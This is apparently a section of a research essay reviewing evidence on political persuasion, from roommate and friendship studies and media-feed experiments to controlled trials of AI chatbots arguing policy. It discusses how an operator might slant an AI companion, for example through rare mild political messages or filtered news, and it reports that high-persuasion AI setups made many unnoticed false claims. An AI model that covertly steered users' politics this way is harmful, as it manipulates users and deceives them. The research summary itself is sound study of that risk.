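Salma Mousa's football experiment in Iraq, published in *Science* in 2020, shows that contact can change how people behave in a shared setting without changing their behavior much elsewhere. Mousa randomly assigned Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes to all-Christian teams or to teams that also included Muslims. Those on mixed teams were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims in general did not consistently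 improve.

A person can evidently come to like and cooperate with particular people without changing their opinion of the group those people belong to. Similarly, someone might be fond of an AI companion, rely on it and talk to it every day without changing their views on immigration. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody on those football teams was arguing for anything. Contact experiments test the effects of time and familiarity alone, while the operator of a political companion would add arguments and stories.

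### Roommates and friends

Strangers and teammates are less close than the friends and partners in Barnes's argument. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired strangers from opposing parties for online conversations, and they warn that their results may not carry over to friends, co-workers or relatives. Researchers can't assign people close friends, but universities assign many first-year students a roommate more or less at random.

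Logan Strother and colleagues surveyed the first-year classes of two large American universities at the start of the year and again seven months later, and more than 1,600 students answered both times. *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* (Strother, 2021), a summary for general readers, reports that 24% of students changed how they described their ideology, and that the changes were minor. Students with a more conservative or more liberal roommate tended to move slightly in that roommate's direction. *US students come round to room-mates' political views* (Basken, 2020) reports that more than three-quarters of students whose roommate had different politics gave the same answer in both surveys. Of those who changed, more than three-quarters moved towards the roommate.

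These proportions give a rough estimate of the effect of sharing a room for most of a year. Out of 100 students whose roommate has different politics, about 24 change their answer, with 18 moving towards the roommate and 6 away, a net movement of 12. If the five possible answers run from far left to far right, each step between them is worth 25 points on a 100-point scale. A net 12 students moving one step each would shift the average of all 100 by 3 points towards the roommate.

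The real effect is probably smaller, because some of those 12 would have moved anyway. A student who starts on the far left can only move right, and any roommate with different politics is also to the right. Strother found that most students who changed became more moderate, and in many cases this would look like movement towards the roommate even if the two had never spoken. The comparison between students with more liberal and more conservative roommates deals with this problem, and the research team calls the influence it found "modest". The data also cover only the first year of college, and Strother notes in PsyPost's *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* that they are from 2009 and 2010.

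Roommates don't choose each other and may not get on. The best evidence on friendship comes from Sciences Po, a French university for the social sciences where most students care a great deal about politics. Before their first year, students spend a week playing games and touring Paris in groups of about 16, which the university forms alphabetically. *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions* (Algan, Dalvit and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of students from the same group with pairs from different groups about six months later. On its political scale, from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), the average gap between two students was 1.93 points.

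Being in the same group for the week narrowed the gap between two students' opinions by 0.16 points and made a lasting friendship between them 17 percentage points more likely. If the week affected opinions only through the friendships it started, the whole effect came from that extra 17% of pairs, and each friendship narrowed the gap by 0.16 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.94 points. That is roughly 65% of the standard deviation of the gaps between students. The paper's introduction gives this figure, while its abstract gives a more cautious 40%. Both are too high if the week also influenced students who didn't stay friends.

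If the gap between two friends narrows by 0.94 points and both move equally, each moves 0.47 points, or about 5 points on a 100-point scale. The 40% figure gives about 3 points each.

Friendship had no significant effect on pairs of students whose politics clearly differed before they arrived. It mainly kept students who already thought alike from drifting apart, partly because friends joined the same political associations and then talked about politics more. An operator who wanted a companion to move users to the opposing political side would be attempting something friendship did not achieve among these students. A companion could recommend a political association, but it could not attend meetings with the user.

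Other student research is mixed. In *Parents, Peers and Political Participation*, Gomez and Pietryka (2025) studied whether students voted, but not whom they voted for. In 2016, randomly assigned roommates were about 5 percentage points more likely than expected by chance to either both vote or both stay home. *Neither influence nor selection* followed political orientation and social ties in two student networks and found that students didn't noticeably adopt their friends' politics or choose friends based on politics.

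### Spouses and families

Married couples agree about politics far more than roommates do, but this does not necessarily mean that spouses strongly influence each other's views. In a 2011 study of thousands of American couples, John Alford and colleagues found that spouses resembled each other more in political attitudes than in personality or physique. They attributed the resemblance partly to whom people marry, rather than to persuasion during the marriage.

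Political agreement between spouses is weak evidence that they influenced each other, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 couples marry, and 800 of them already agree on politics. Over the next twenty years, 20% of the couples who agree divorce, as do 30% of those who disagree. That leaves 640 couples who agree and 140 who don't. Agreement among the remaining couples has risen from 80% to 82%, although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher with no data from the time of the weddings could mistake the whole 82% for influence.

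Couples also live through the same things. They pay the same mortgage, send their children to the same school and often watch the same news. If both turn against the government when the local hospital closes, their views have changed together without either persuading the other.

Individual stories have the same weakness. Algan and colleagues describe how Jacques Chirac, the future French president, arrived at Sciences Po in 1951 as a young communist sympathizer, became close to a classmate from an aristocratic family, married her and later led the French right. Her family's influence may well have mattered, but Chirac may also have already been losing interest in communism, or have seen better career prospects on the right. We can't know how his politics would have developed if he had married someone else.

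The effect of conversation is also hard to isolate within families, because parents and children share genes and a home as well as eighteen years of conversation. Gomez and Pietryka found that roommates' influence on turnout was similar in size to the association between students' turnout and their parents', though it was larger for women and smaller for men. Only the roommate estimate comes from random assignment, so parents' true influence could be well below the association. Even so, someone a student had known for a few months could have an influence comparable to a parent's, at least on whether the student voted.

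### How strong a benchmark the "opinionated partner" is

No experiment has measured how far a "fairly charismatic and opinionated" partner, in Barnes's phrase, moves someone's politics. The closest causal estimates are for roommates, who shift a person's overall left-right position by 3 points or less over most of an academic year, and friends, who shift it by 3 to 5 points over about six months. Overall position is probably harder to move than an opinion on a single policy, so comparing these estimates with the 2 or 3 points from deep canvassing makes close ties look somewhat weaker than they are.

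An opinionated partner argues on purpose and has years to do it, so the effect should be larger than a roommate's 3 points, though nobody knows by how much. An effect three times as large, about 9 points, would be a huge success for a political campaign, but most people with firm views would still be on the same side. Barnes's benchmark is therefore much less dramatic than you would guess from the resemblance between husbands and wives.

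Even the roommate's 3 points would be valuable to a company that gave every user a companion with the same politics, because all the companions would push in the same direction. Among roommates, liberals pull conservatives to the left and conservatives pull liberals to the right, so most of the effect cancels out. Over the year of Strother's study, the share of liberals fell only from 47% to 44% and the share of conservatives rose only from 18% to 19%. If the companion had as much influence as an ordinary roommate, it could move the average position of the company's users by up to 3 points.

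## Months of exposure to news, feeds and content creators

People choose their news channel, the accounts they follow and the chatbot they talk to, whereas campaign leaflets arrive unrequested. They return to these sources every day, often for reasons unrelated to politics, and whoever runs the sources can slant them. If lack of time limits persuasion, as Barnes argues, then changing what people watch or scroll through for weeks should shift their views much more than a canvasser's visit does. Several groups of researchers have tested this by changing people's media and then measuring their views.

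### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead, and later published the experiment as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. The participants reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans, according to CJR (2022). Wonkette's *New Study* reports that 304 of the 763 participants earned $15 for each hour of CNN, provided they could answer simple quiz questions about the programmes. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week for about a month.

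Their views moved a little. In a comparison of media experiments, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that viewers' opinion of Donald Trump fell by about 0.07 SD and that their party preferences shifted towards the Democrats by the same amount. Opinions of Joe Biden and attitudes to issues in the news moved by about 0.05 SD, which was not statistically significant. If the SD is 25 points on a 100-point scale, 0.07 SD is a little under 2 points. That is a small change for about 24 hours of television, but the viewers were committed partisans during a presidential campaign.

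In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla describe "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network reports or ignores information depending on whether it helps the network's side. Someone who changes channels therefore hears about events that their usual channel barely mentioned. A companion that summarizes the news could filter it in the same way without making a false statement.

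Broockman told The College Fix that the participants returned to Fox and to their earlier beliefs once the payments stopped. The effect may have worn off by itself, as the effect of the Texas television advertisements did, or Fox may have persuaded its viewers back. In a talk that PolitiFact covered, Broockman said that partisan media has power "in part because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

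### Changing people's feeds

The largest experiments on social media found almost no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for three months. In a study of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithm that selects and ranks posts with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for a random share of users. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change. In a second experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

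Paying people to leave Facebook altogether had a somewhat larger effect. In an experiment with about 2,700 users, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that four weeks without Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD and left people knowing less about the news. In a much larger experiment in 2020, six weeks off the platform appeared to reduce reported votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

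*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the results at Meta. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers recruited American users, noted which feed each already used, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had started on the algorithmic feed. The experiment could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm off, as at Meta, and of switching it on.

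Switching the algorithmic feed off had no detectable effect on political views, but switching it on moved people to the right. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to have a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky (41% against 33%). The effect on an index of all the questions about policy and current events was 0.12 SD. The estimated effect on party loyalty and hostility to the other party was close to zero (−0.004 SD).

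The accounts people followed help explain why the two switches had such different effects. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news outlets. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After seven weeks on the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it still follows the accounts it recommended. If the same happened on Facebook, the Meta experiments show that switching an algorithm off changes little, but they don't rule out that the algorithm had an effect earlier.

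The difference may have other causes. People who chose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm from people who accepted the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, and the difference remained, but they could not adjust for personality. X and Facebook also have different owners and different amounts of political content. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views stayed largely the same, though the sample was too small to be sure.

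If Gauthier and colleagues are right, a company that gave its companion a political slant and later removed it might not undo its effect. Although a companion has no list of followed accounts, it can recommend podcasts, newsletters and groups that would keep reaching the user after the company changed its instructions. An experiment that removed the slant for long-standing users could also find no effect, even if the slant had influenced them considerably when they first encountered it.

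### Following content creators through an election

In the experiment that comes closest to testing an AI companion, Chmel, Kim and their colleagues studied people who make short videos. People who follow a cook or a comedian on TikTok often feel that they know the creator, a one-sided bond that psychologists call a parasocial relationship. The researchers wanted to know whether such a creator can change followers' politics, and whether it helps to talk about politics only now and then.

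They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From mid-August to late December 2024, they encouraged most of these people to follow five creators who were new to them, picked by an algorithm to suit their tastes. There were three kinds of creator:

- Mostly apolitical creators made videos about food, fashion, celebrities and the like. They also belonged to a fellowship run by the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make around ten videos each on climate, democracy, the economy or health. These conveyed liberal ideas without endorsing a party. About 20% of the videos that these creators posted during the experiment touched on politics.
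- Political creators covered the news from a progressive and often openly partisan viewpoint, and 77% of their videos were political.
- Non-political creators served as a placebo. They took up the same amount of attention but rarely mentioned politics.

A control group received no recommendations, and another group received the initiative's messages by text and email every two weeks.

To make sure people watched, the researchers offered some of them $20 for passing each of nine quizzes on the non-political parts of the videos. The main results compare these people, about 360 for each kind of creator, with a control group of about 725. They reported watching 11 to 15 more videos from each creator than the control group did. The researchers surveyed everyone in late October, just before the presidential election, and again in January.

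The table gives the main effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean movement towards liberal views or the Democrats. An asterisk marks results that Chmel and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Mostly apolitical creators, against control | Political creators, against control | Mostly apolitical creators, against placebo | Political creators, against placebo |
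|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy attitudes, October | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15* | 0.12* |
| Policy attitudes, January | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Favourability to the Democrats, October | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09* | 0.13* |
| Donations to liberal causes, January | 0.21* | 0.15* | 0.19* | 0.13* |
| All political positions combined, October | 0.04 | 0.08* | 0.11* | 0.15* |
| All political positions combined, January | 0.08 | 0.10* | 0.09 | 0.11* |

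The effect on policy attitudes in October was 0.12 to 0.15 SD compared with the placebo group, who followed non-political creators, but 0.05 SD or less and not significant compared with people who carried on as usual. The estimates differ because the placebo group moved about 0.1 SD to the right, a shift that was only marginally significant. The researchers suggest that following anyone new led people to spend more time on social media, and that this moved them to the right either because the political content there was fairly balanced, and so to the right of this young, mostly liberal sample, or because conservative videos were more persuasive. If so, the progressive creators mainly offset the rightward effect of spending more time online. By January, the differences in policy attitudes had disappeared.

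Donations are better evidence. In January, participants divided $100 among ten charities, knowing that the researchers would pay out 50 randomly chosen allocations. In the control group, 61% gave something to a liberal cause. The figure was 13 percentage points higher among followers of the mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among followers of the political ones. These results, along with large gains in knowledge of current affairs, held up best after a correction for the 94 comparisons the researchers made. After the same correction, a significant result on attitudes to policies and parties still had up to a 30% chance of being a false positive.

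Evidence on voting is weaker still. Followers of the political creators were 6 percentage points more likely than the placebo group to report having voted for Kamala Harris, but only 3 points more likely than the control group. If their party loyalty had shifted, one would expect them to be more likely to report voting for Democrats in the House and Senate races too, but they were not. Chmel and colleagues treat the Harris result with caution. The creators had no detectable effect on whether people voted.

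### Whether trust makes occasional politics more persuasive

The mostly apolitical creators produced about as much change as the political ones with far fewer political videos. Participants watched roughly 60 videos from their five creators. If a fifth of these were political, followers of the mostly apolitical creators saw about 12 political videos. Videos typically ran under a minute, so this was about ten minutes of politics in more than four months. Followers of the political creators saw about 46 political videos, or a little over an hour.

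Chmel and colleagues attribute the difference to trust. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more trustworthy than the political ones, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale in October and 0.29 in January. Persuasion also seemed greatest among participants who felt most connected to their creators and trusted them most. If trust is the reason, it matters a great deal for companions, which rarely talk about politics and are mostly useful or pleasant.

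But the experiment doesn't isolate trust. Dividing each effect by the number of political videos assumes that the fortieth video persuades as much as the first. If the first few videos have most of the effect, creators who post little politics will look more persuasive per video even if nobody trusts them more. The videos also differed in content. The initiative helped its fellows make fact-checked videos on climate, democracy, the economy and health, and the survey and the charities covered the same four subjects. The political creators, most of whom were not fellows, talked about whatever was in the news.

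The link between feeling connected and being persuaded is open to doubt too, since the researchers asked about trust after people had watched the videos. Someone who comes to agree with a creator may trust them more as a result. Participants also felt about equally connected to both kinds of political messenger, although they found the mostly apolitical creators more credible.

The text and email messages summarized the same material without a trusted person presenting it. They raised donations to liberal causes by 0.08 SD, compared with 0.21 SD for the mostly apolitical creators, a statistically significant difference. The effects on policy attitudes were too similar to distinguish statistically. A familiar presenter therefore seems to increase the effect, at least on donations, though videos also hold people's attention better than bullet points, and participants had a financial reason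 to watch the videos closely.

Co-authors from the Better Internet Initiative helped design the experiment and interpret its results, and they had an interest in finding that the initiative's fellows are effective. They had no access to the data, and the academic co-authors had registered the main analyses in advance. But the analysis of trust is exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm it. In the best design, the same creator would deliver the same political message to some followers after months of apolitical videos and to others straight away.

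Chmel and colleagues think their estimates may be too low, because people who choose their own creator probably form stronger bonds than people paid to follow one. This is plausible, but people who choose a creator are also more likely to share that creator's politics already, so their views have less room to change.

### Why estimates from cable television are larger

Research on Fox News's channel number suggests much larger effects than any of these experiments. Viewers flicking up through the channels are more likely to stop at a low number, and cable companies gave Fox different numbers in different places. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used these differences as a natural experiment. The Republican vote share was about 0.3 points higher where a low number led people to watch an average of 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week. They then modelled how people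 choose channels and how their views change as they watch. According to the model, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 without Fox, and more than 6 points lower in 2008.

The estimate of 0.3 points for 2.5 minutes can't be a general rate. The participants who switched to CNN watched about 140 times as much, so at that rate their votes would have shifted by more than 40 points. The 2.5-minute average must come mostly from a few people who watched a lot more. If one person in a hundred watched an extra 250 minutes a week and nobody else changed, 30% of those people would have had to switch to the Republicans to raise the party's share by 0.3 points. That is still far more than Broockman and Kalla's experiment suggests.

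One likely reason is duration, since a cable channel can keep the same number for years, while the experiment lasted a month. The viewers also differ. Someone who starts watching Fox because it happens to be on channel 25 probably has less settled views than a Republican who already watches it 14 hours a week. Viewers may also pass on what they hear to people who never watch, and the channel estimates include those people's votes.

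The estimates also depend on assumptions that randomization would make unnecessary. One is that cable companies didn't give Fox better channel numbers in places that were already becoming more Republican. Martin and Yurukoglu checked that channel numbers were unrelated to local traits that predict voting, and to how much people watched Fox by satellite, where the cable numbers don't apply. Another is that channel numbers affected votes only by changing how much people watched Fox. The estimate of 6 points also assumes that the result for people whose viewing depended on the channel number applies to everyone who watched Fox, and that the model correctly describes how viewers' opinions developed over several years.

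Even so, these estimates are some of the best support for Barnes's side. No experiment has lasted for years, but people might use a companion for that long. If an operator could expect an effect like that of Fox over eight years, a one- or two-month test would miss most of it.

### When months of exposure change views

A source can influence people even if it makes up a small share of their media, but it does seem to need a consistent lean. X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by only 3 percentage points, and the progressive creators accounted for about 6% of the YouTube videos their followers watched, yet both had some effect. Facebook's chronological feed changed people's political content more visibly, but much of what it added came from moderate friends and politically mixed sources, so it didn't push people consistently in one direction. What counts as a lean also depends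 on the user. If the placebo group's move to the right was real, balanced content can shift people whose own views are some way from the middle.

The amount of political content matters less than Barnes's argument would suggest. About 24 hours of CNN moved opinions by 0.05 to 0.07 SD, while ten minutes of politics from mostly apolitical creators moved them by between about zero and 0.21 SD, depending on the outcome and the comparison. A single deep canvassing conversation, also about ten minutes long, moved them by 0.08 SD. These studies differ in their participants and questions, so ranking their effects means little, but if effects grew steadily with time, CNN's would have been far larger. Following political creators doesn't always change attitudes either. According to Chmel and colleagues, *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026),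 a month-long field experiment with college students, found no change.

Views of parties and candidates may be an exception. The mostly apolitical creators had little effect on these views compared with the control group. The political creators, who criticized the Republican Party in 30% of their videos, lowered opinions of it by 0.07 SD. To change how users vote, and not just their views on health insurance, an operator would probably have to mention parties and candidates often enough for users to notice.

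Researchers paid participants in nearly all of these experiments to accept a change in their media, and far fewer would have done so without payment. When Chmel and colleagues only recommended creators, or paid people a dollar for each one they followed, viewing rose about 30% as much as it did with the quizzes, and recall rose about 15% as much. Followers who chose a creator themselves can also leave quickly. Chmel and colleagues cite work by Kim and York, who found that frequent commenters on Instagram accounts disengaged when the accounts suddenly turned political after the start of the war between Israel and Hamas.

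Unlike the researchers, a company with a popular companion already has users and doesn't have to pay them. It also has more to lose, because people who use the app for company can close it if it starts lecturing them about immigration. Users who disagree with the message are the most likely to leave, and they are the ones the company most wants to reach. The company therefore has good reason to keep political messages rare and mild, whether or not rarity makes each one more convincing.

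## What one conversation with an AI changes

When someone argues about a policy with an AI for about ten minutes, their opinion of it moves by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. An advertisement about a presidential candidate moves viewers by about a point right after they watch it, and a roommate seems to move a student's general politics by 3 points or less over most of a year. These figures measure different things at different times, and for the AI figure, researchers surveyed people again within minutes of the conversation. The effect is still large, and several research teams have found similar shifts with different models and questions.

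### How the experiments work

Most recent experiments follow much the same procedure as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science*:

1. A participant, paid through an online survey platform, rates their agreement with statements about one policy from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assign the participant to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that has none.
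3. Hidden instructions tell the AI which position to argue for and how.
4. The participant and the AI exchange between 2 and 10 rounds of messages.
5. The participant rates the same statements again, and the researchers compare the two groups.

A control group is especially important when the AI always argues against the participant's first answer. Someone who carelessly answers 90 will probably give a lower number the second time even if the conversation has no effect, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count that drop as persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) used an AI that argued against most participants' starting views, and they warn that their overall before-and-after shift isn't a clean estimate of persuasion.

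### Attitudes to policies

Hackenburg and his colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The average effect across the conditions they tested was 9.4 points. It was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position and so had more room to move toward it.

The most obvious objection to the result is that participants were paid. They did stay longer than they had to, averaging 7 rounds and 9 minutes when 2 rounds would have earned the same fee. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change "under enforced exposure". The 9.4 points therefore measure the effect once a person is paying attention.

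The choice of issues also made participants easier to persuade. The researchers picked the first ten policies because they had moderate public support, so opinions could move in either direction. Many participants probably had no firm view on the policy they were given, and changing their answer had no consequences for them.

Much of the effect doesn't require a conversation. In the *Science* version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), some participants only read a 200-word message written by the AI. A message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and talking to the model moved it by about 3 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. Reading a message thus had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of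 political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes earlier results in which deep conversations with a bot worked no better than a single basic argument. The *Science* experiments are larger than those earlier studies, so conversation probably does help. But a companion could get most of the effect by including one well-argued paragraph in a reply, provided the user reads it.

The researchers also trained models to be more persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify, but about 0.6 points to that of commercial models. One small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o,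 a much larger model.

Barnes had imagined a developer training on 30 million conversations. Training on about 60,000 produced a real but modest gain in persuasiveness. As in Barnes's plan, the training rewarded only the opinions people gave straight after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

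### Preferences between candidates

Opinions of well-known candidates change less. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential, 2025 Canadian federal or 2025 Polish presidential election. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), the AI was told to remain respectful, rely on facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences.

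An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, AIs moved voters who favoured the other side by about 10 points. The American effects were probably smaller partly because Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates and were strongly attached to their parties. Canvassers face the same obstacles late in a presidential campaign. The American effects were still larger than the typical effect of video advertisements.

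The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the effect didn't depend on surprising them.

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the published referee reports on an earlier draft, one referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale, since small movements in ratings may change few votes. Another doubted that shifts of 2 or 3 points would matter in an election full of competing messages and suspected that people willing to chat with a bot are more open to new arguments than voters in general.

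### Conversations against advertisements

Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from earlier studies with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested advertisements and AI conversations in the same experiment, the first of two, which together had 19,145 participants. Some Americans watched a 30- to 60-second video in which an advocate argued that unauthorized immigrants should be eligible for the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. Others discussed the policy with an AI that took the same side, and a control group watched something unrelated.

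The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 20.3. On a second issue, raising the minimum wage, the AI persuaded 13.6% of people to oppose the increase. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers used a result from an earlier experiment, adjusted to 5.9 percentage points for differences between the participants.

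The video won over 13 people in a hundred, which would be a very large effect for a campaign advertisement. But these people gave their opinion of a policy, not their vote, immediately after watching the whole video. The AI was tested under the same favorable conditions, so comparing the two is more useful than either figure alone. On immigration, the AI was about one and a half times as effective as the video.

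The AI conversation also took longer than the video. The AI wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, which take at least two minutes to read, so the video may well have persuaded more people per minute. That would matter more to a campaign, which has to buy every minute of attention, than to a company whose users already spend time with its AI companion.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested newer models, which argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted views the most (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the least (11.8). All four models had more success moving people towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. This doesn't prove that they argue better for liberal policies, because different people heard each side.

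### Conversations with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far, comparing AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policies that everyone argued about, and the best persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect on policy attitudes, compared with a non-political chat.

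| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four rounds of competition | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with a tool that let them study and practise against the AI | 9.7 |
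| AI held to human speed and message length | None | About 9.7 |
| AI | None | About 13 |

No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The conditions suited the AI in some ways, because everyone had to type, nobody could paste in prepared text, and canvassers usually work face to face. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the contest can't show whether an AI would beat a friend, which is the comparison in Barnes's argument.

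The comparison with human conversation partners helps answer the objection that survey participants guess what the researchers want and oblige them. Someone who has just heard 14 minutes of argument for a policy can guess the desired answer. But so could the people who talked to an ordinary member of the public, and they moved by only 4.7 points. Even if that whole shift was politeness, more than 8 of the AI's 13 points would remain. This assumes that both groups were equally eager to please, which may not be quite true if a fluent argument makes the desired answer more obvious. Some of the AI's effect was also still detectable 5 to 10 months later, which politeness would hardly explain.

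### Many facts, delivered fast

The AI's advantage in the contest seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the AI had to wait as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Participants who talked to the slower AI rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well they felt understood were only 7 points lower. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

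The 2025 experiments had similar results. Researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight strategies, and providing facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the AI to use deep canvassing worked worse than that simple instruction. But in door-to-door canvassing, the main strength of the method was that its effect lasted, which a survey taken minutes later can't detect.

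When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the fact-based strategy and 78% with the others. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

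People were bad at noticing the errors. In the contest with human experts, the share of false claims in a conversation was barely correlated with whether the participant felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05). But survey participants never see the AI again, while a companion's user might discover a mistake a week later and trust the companion less from then on.

Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence against this explanation. They used the same fact-based instruction and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers didn't change opinions more than others did, while those that urged the person to act, such as by calling a representative, changed them most. This last finding is only a correlation, since the AI may have suggested action when people were already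 changing their minds. The instruction was randomly assigned, however, so its failure to help overall is harder to dismiss.

The experiment that slowed the AI down was also randomized, but it limited everything the AI could say, including facts, examples and replies to objections. It is therefore good evidence that how much the AI says matters, but weaker evidence that the facts are the important part.

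For companions, how much the chatbot writes may matter more. A chatbot made for company often writes a sentence or two at a time, like a friend. If it kept to that style, its advantage over a skilled human would probably shrink or disappear, but even without that advantage it would be as persuasive as a coached world-class debater. A general assistant that answers in long paragraphs keeps the advantage.

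*The Sound of Persuasion*, a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, shows that AI can also persuade people by voice. In the experiment, about 4,300 people spoke by telephone with lifelike AI voices. The calls lasted two or three minutes and concerned spending on defence or on help for the poor, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век. Calls that short hold a few hundred words at most. The AI asked for each person's view and then argued for the opposite one. On average, views moved towards the AI's side, and more so on defence. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but female voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes.

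### Arguing back

How much a conversation changes someone's mind depends on the listener's behaviour as well as the AI's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants were told they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

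Tomaino's explanation is that people argue partly to change the other person's mind, and many believe an AI has no real opinion to change. They therefore see little point in defending their own view and become more open to the opposing one.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to politics. People may defend their views on immigration more readily than their views on exercise, whether they are talking to a person or an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI that argued against conspiracy theories was about equally persuasive whether people thought it was a human or a machine. If Tomaino is right, a companion designed to seem like a person with its own opinions might provoke more arguments than a plain assistant, and so lose some of its influence.

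### From opinions to actions

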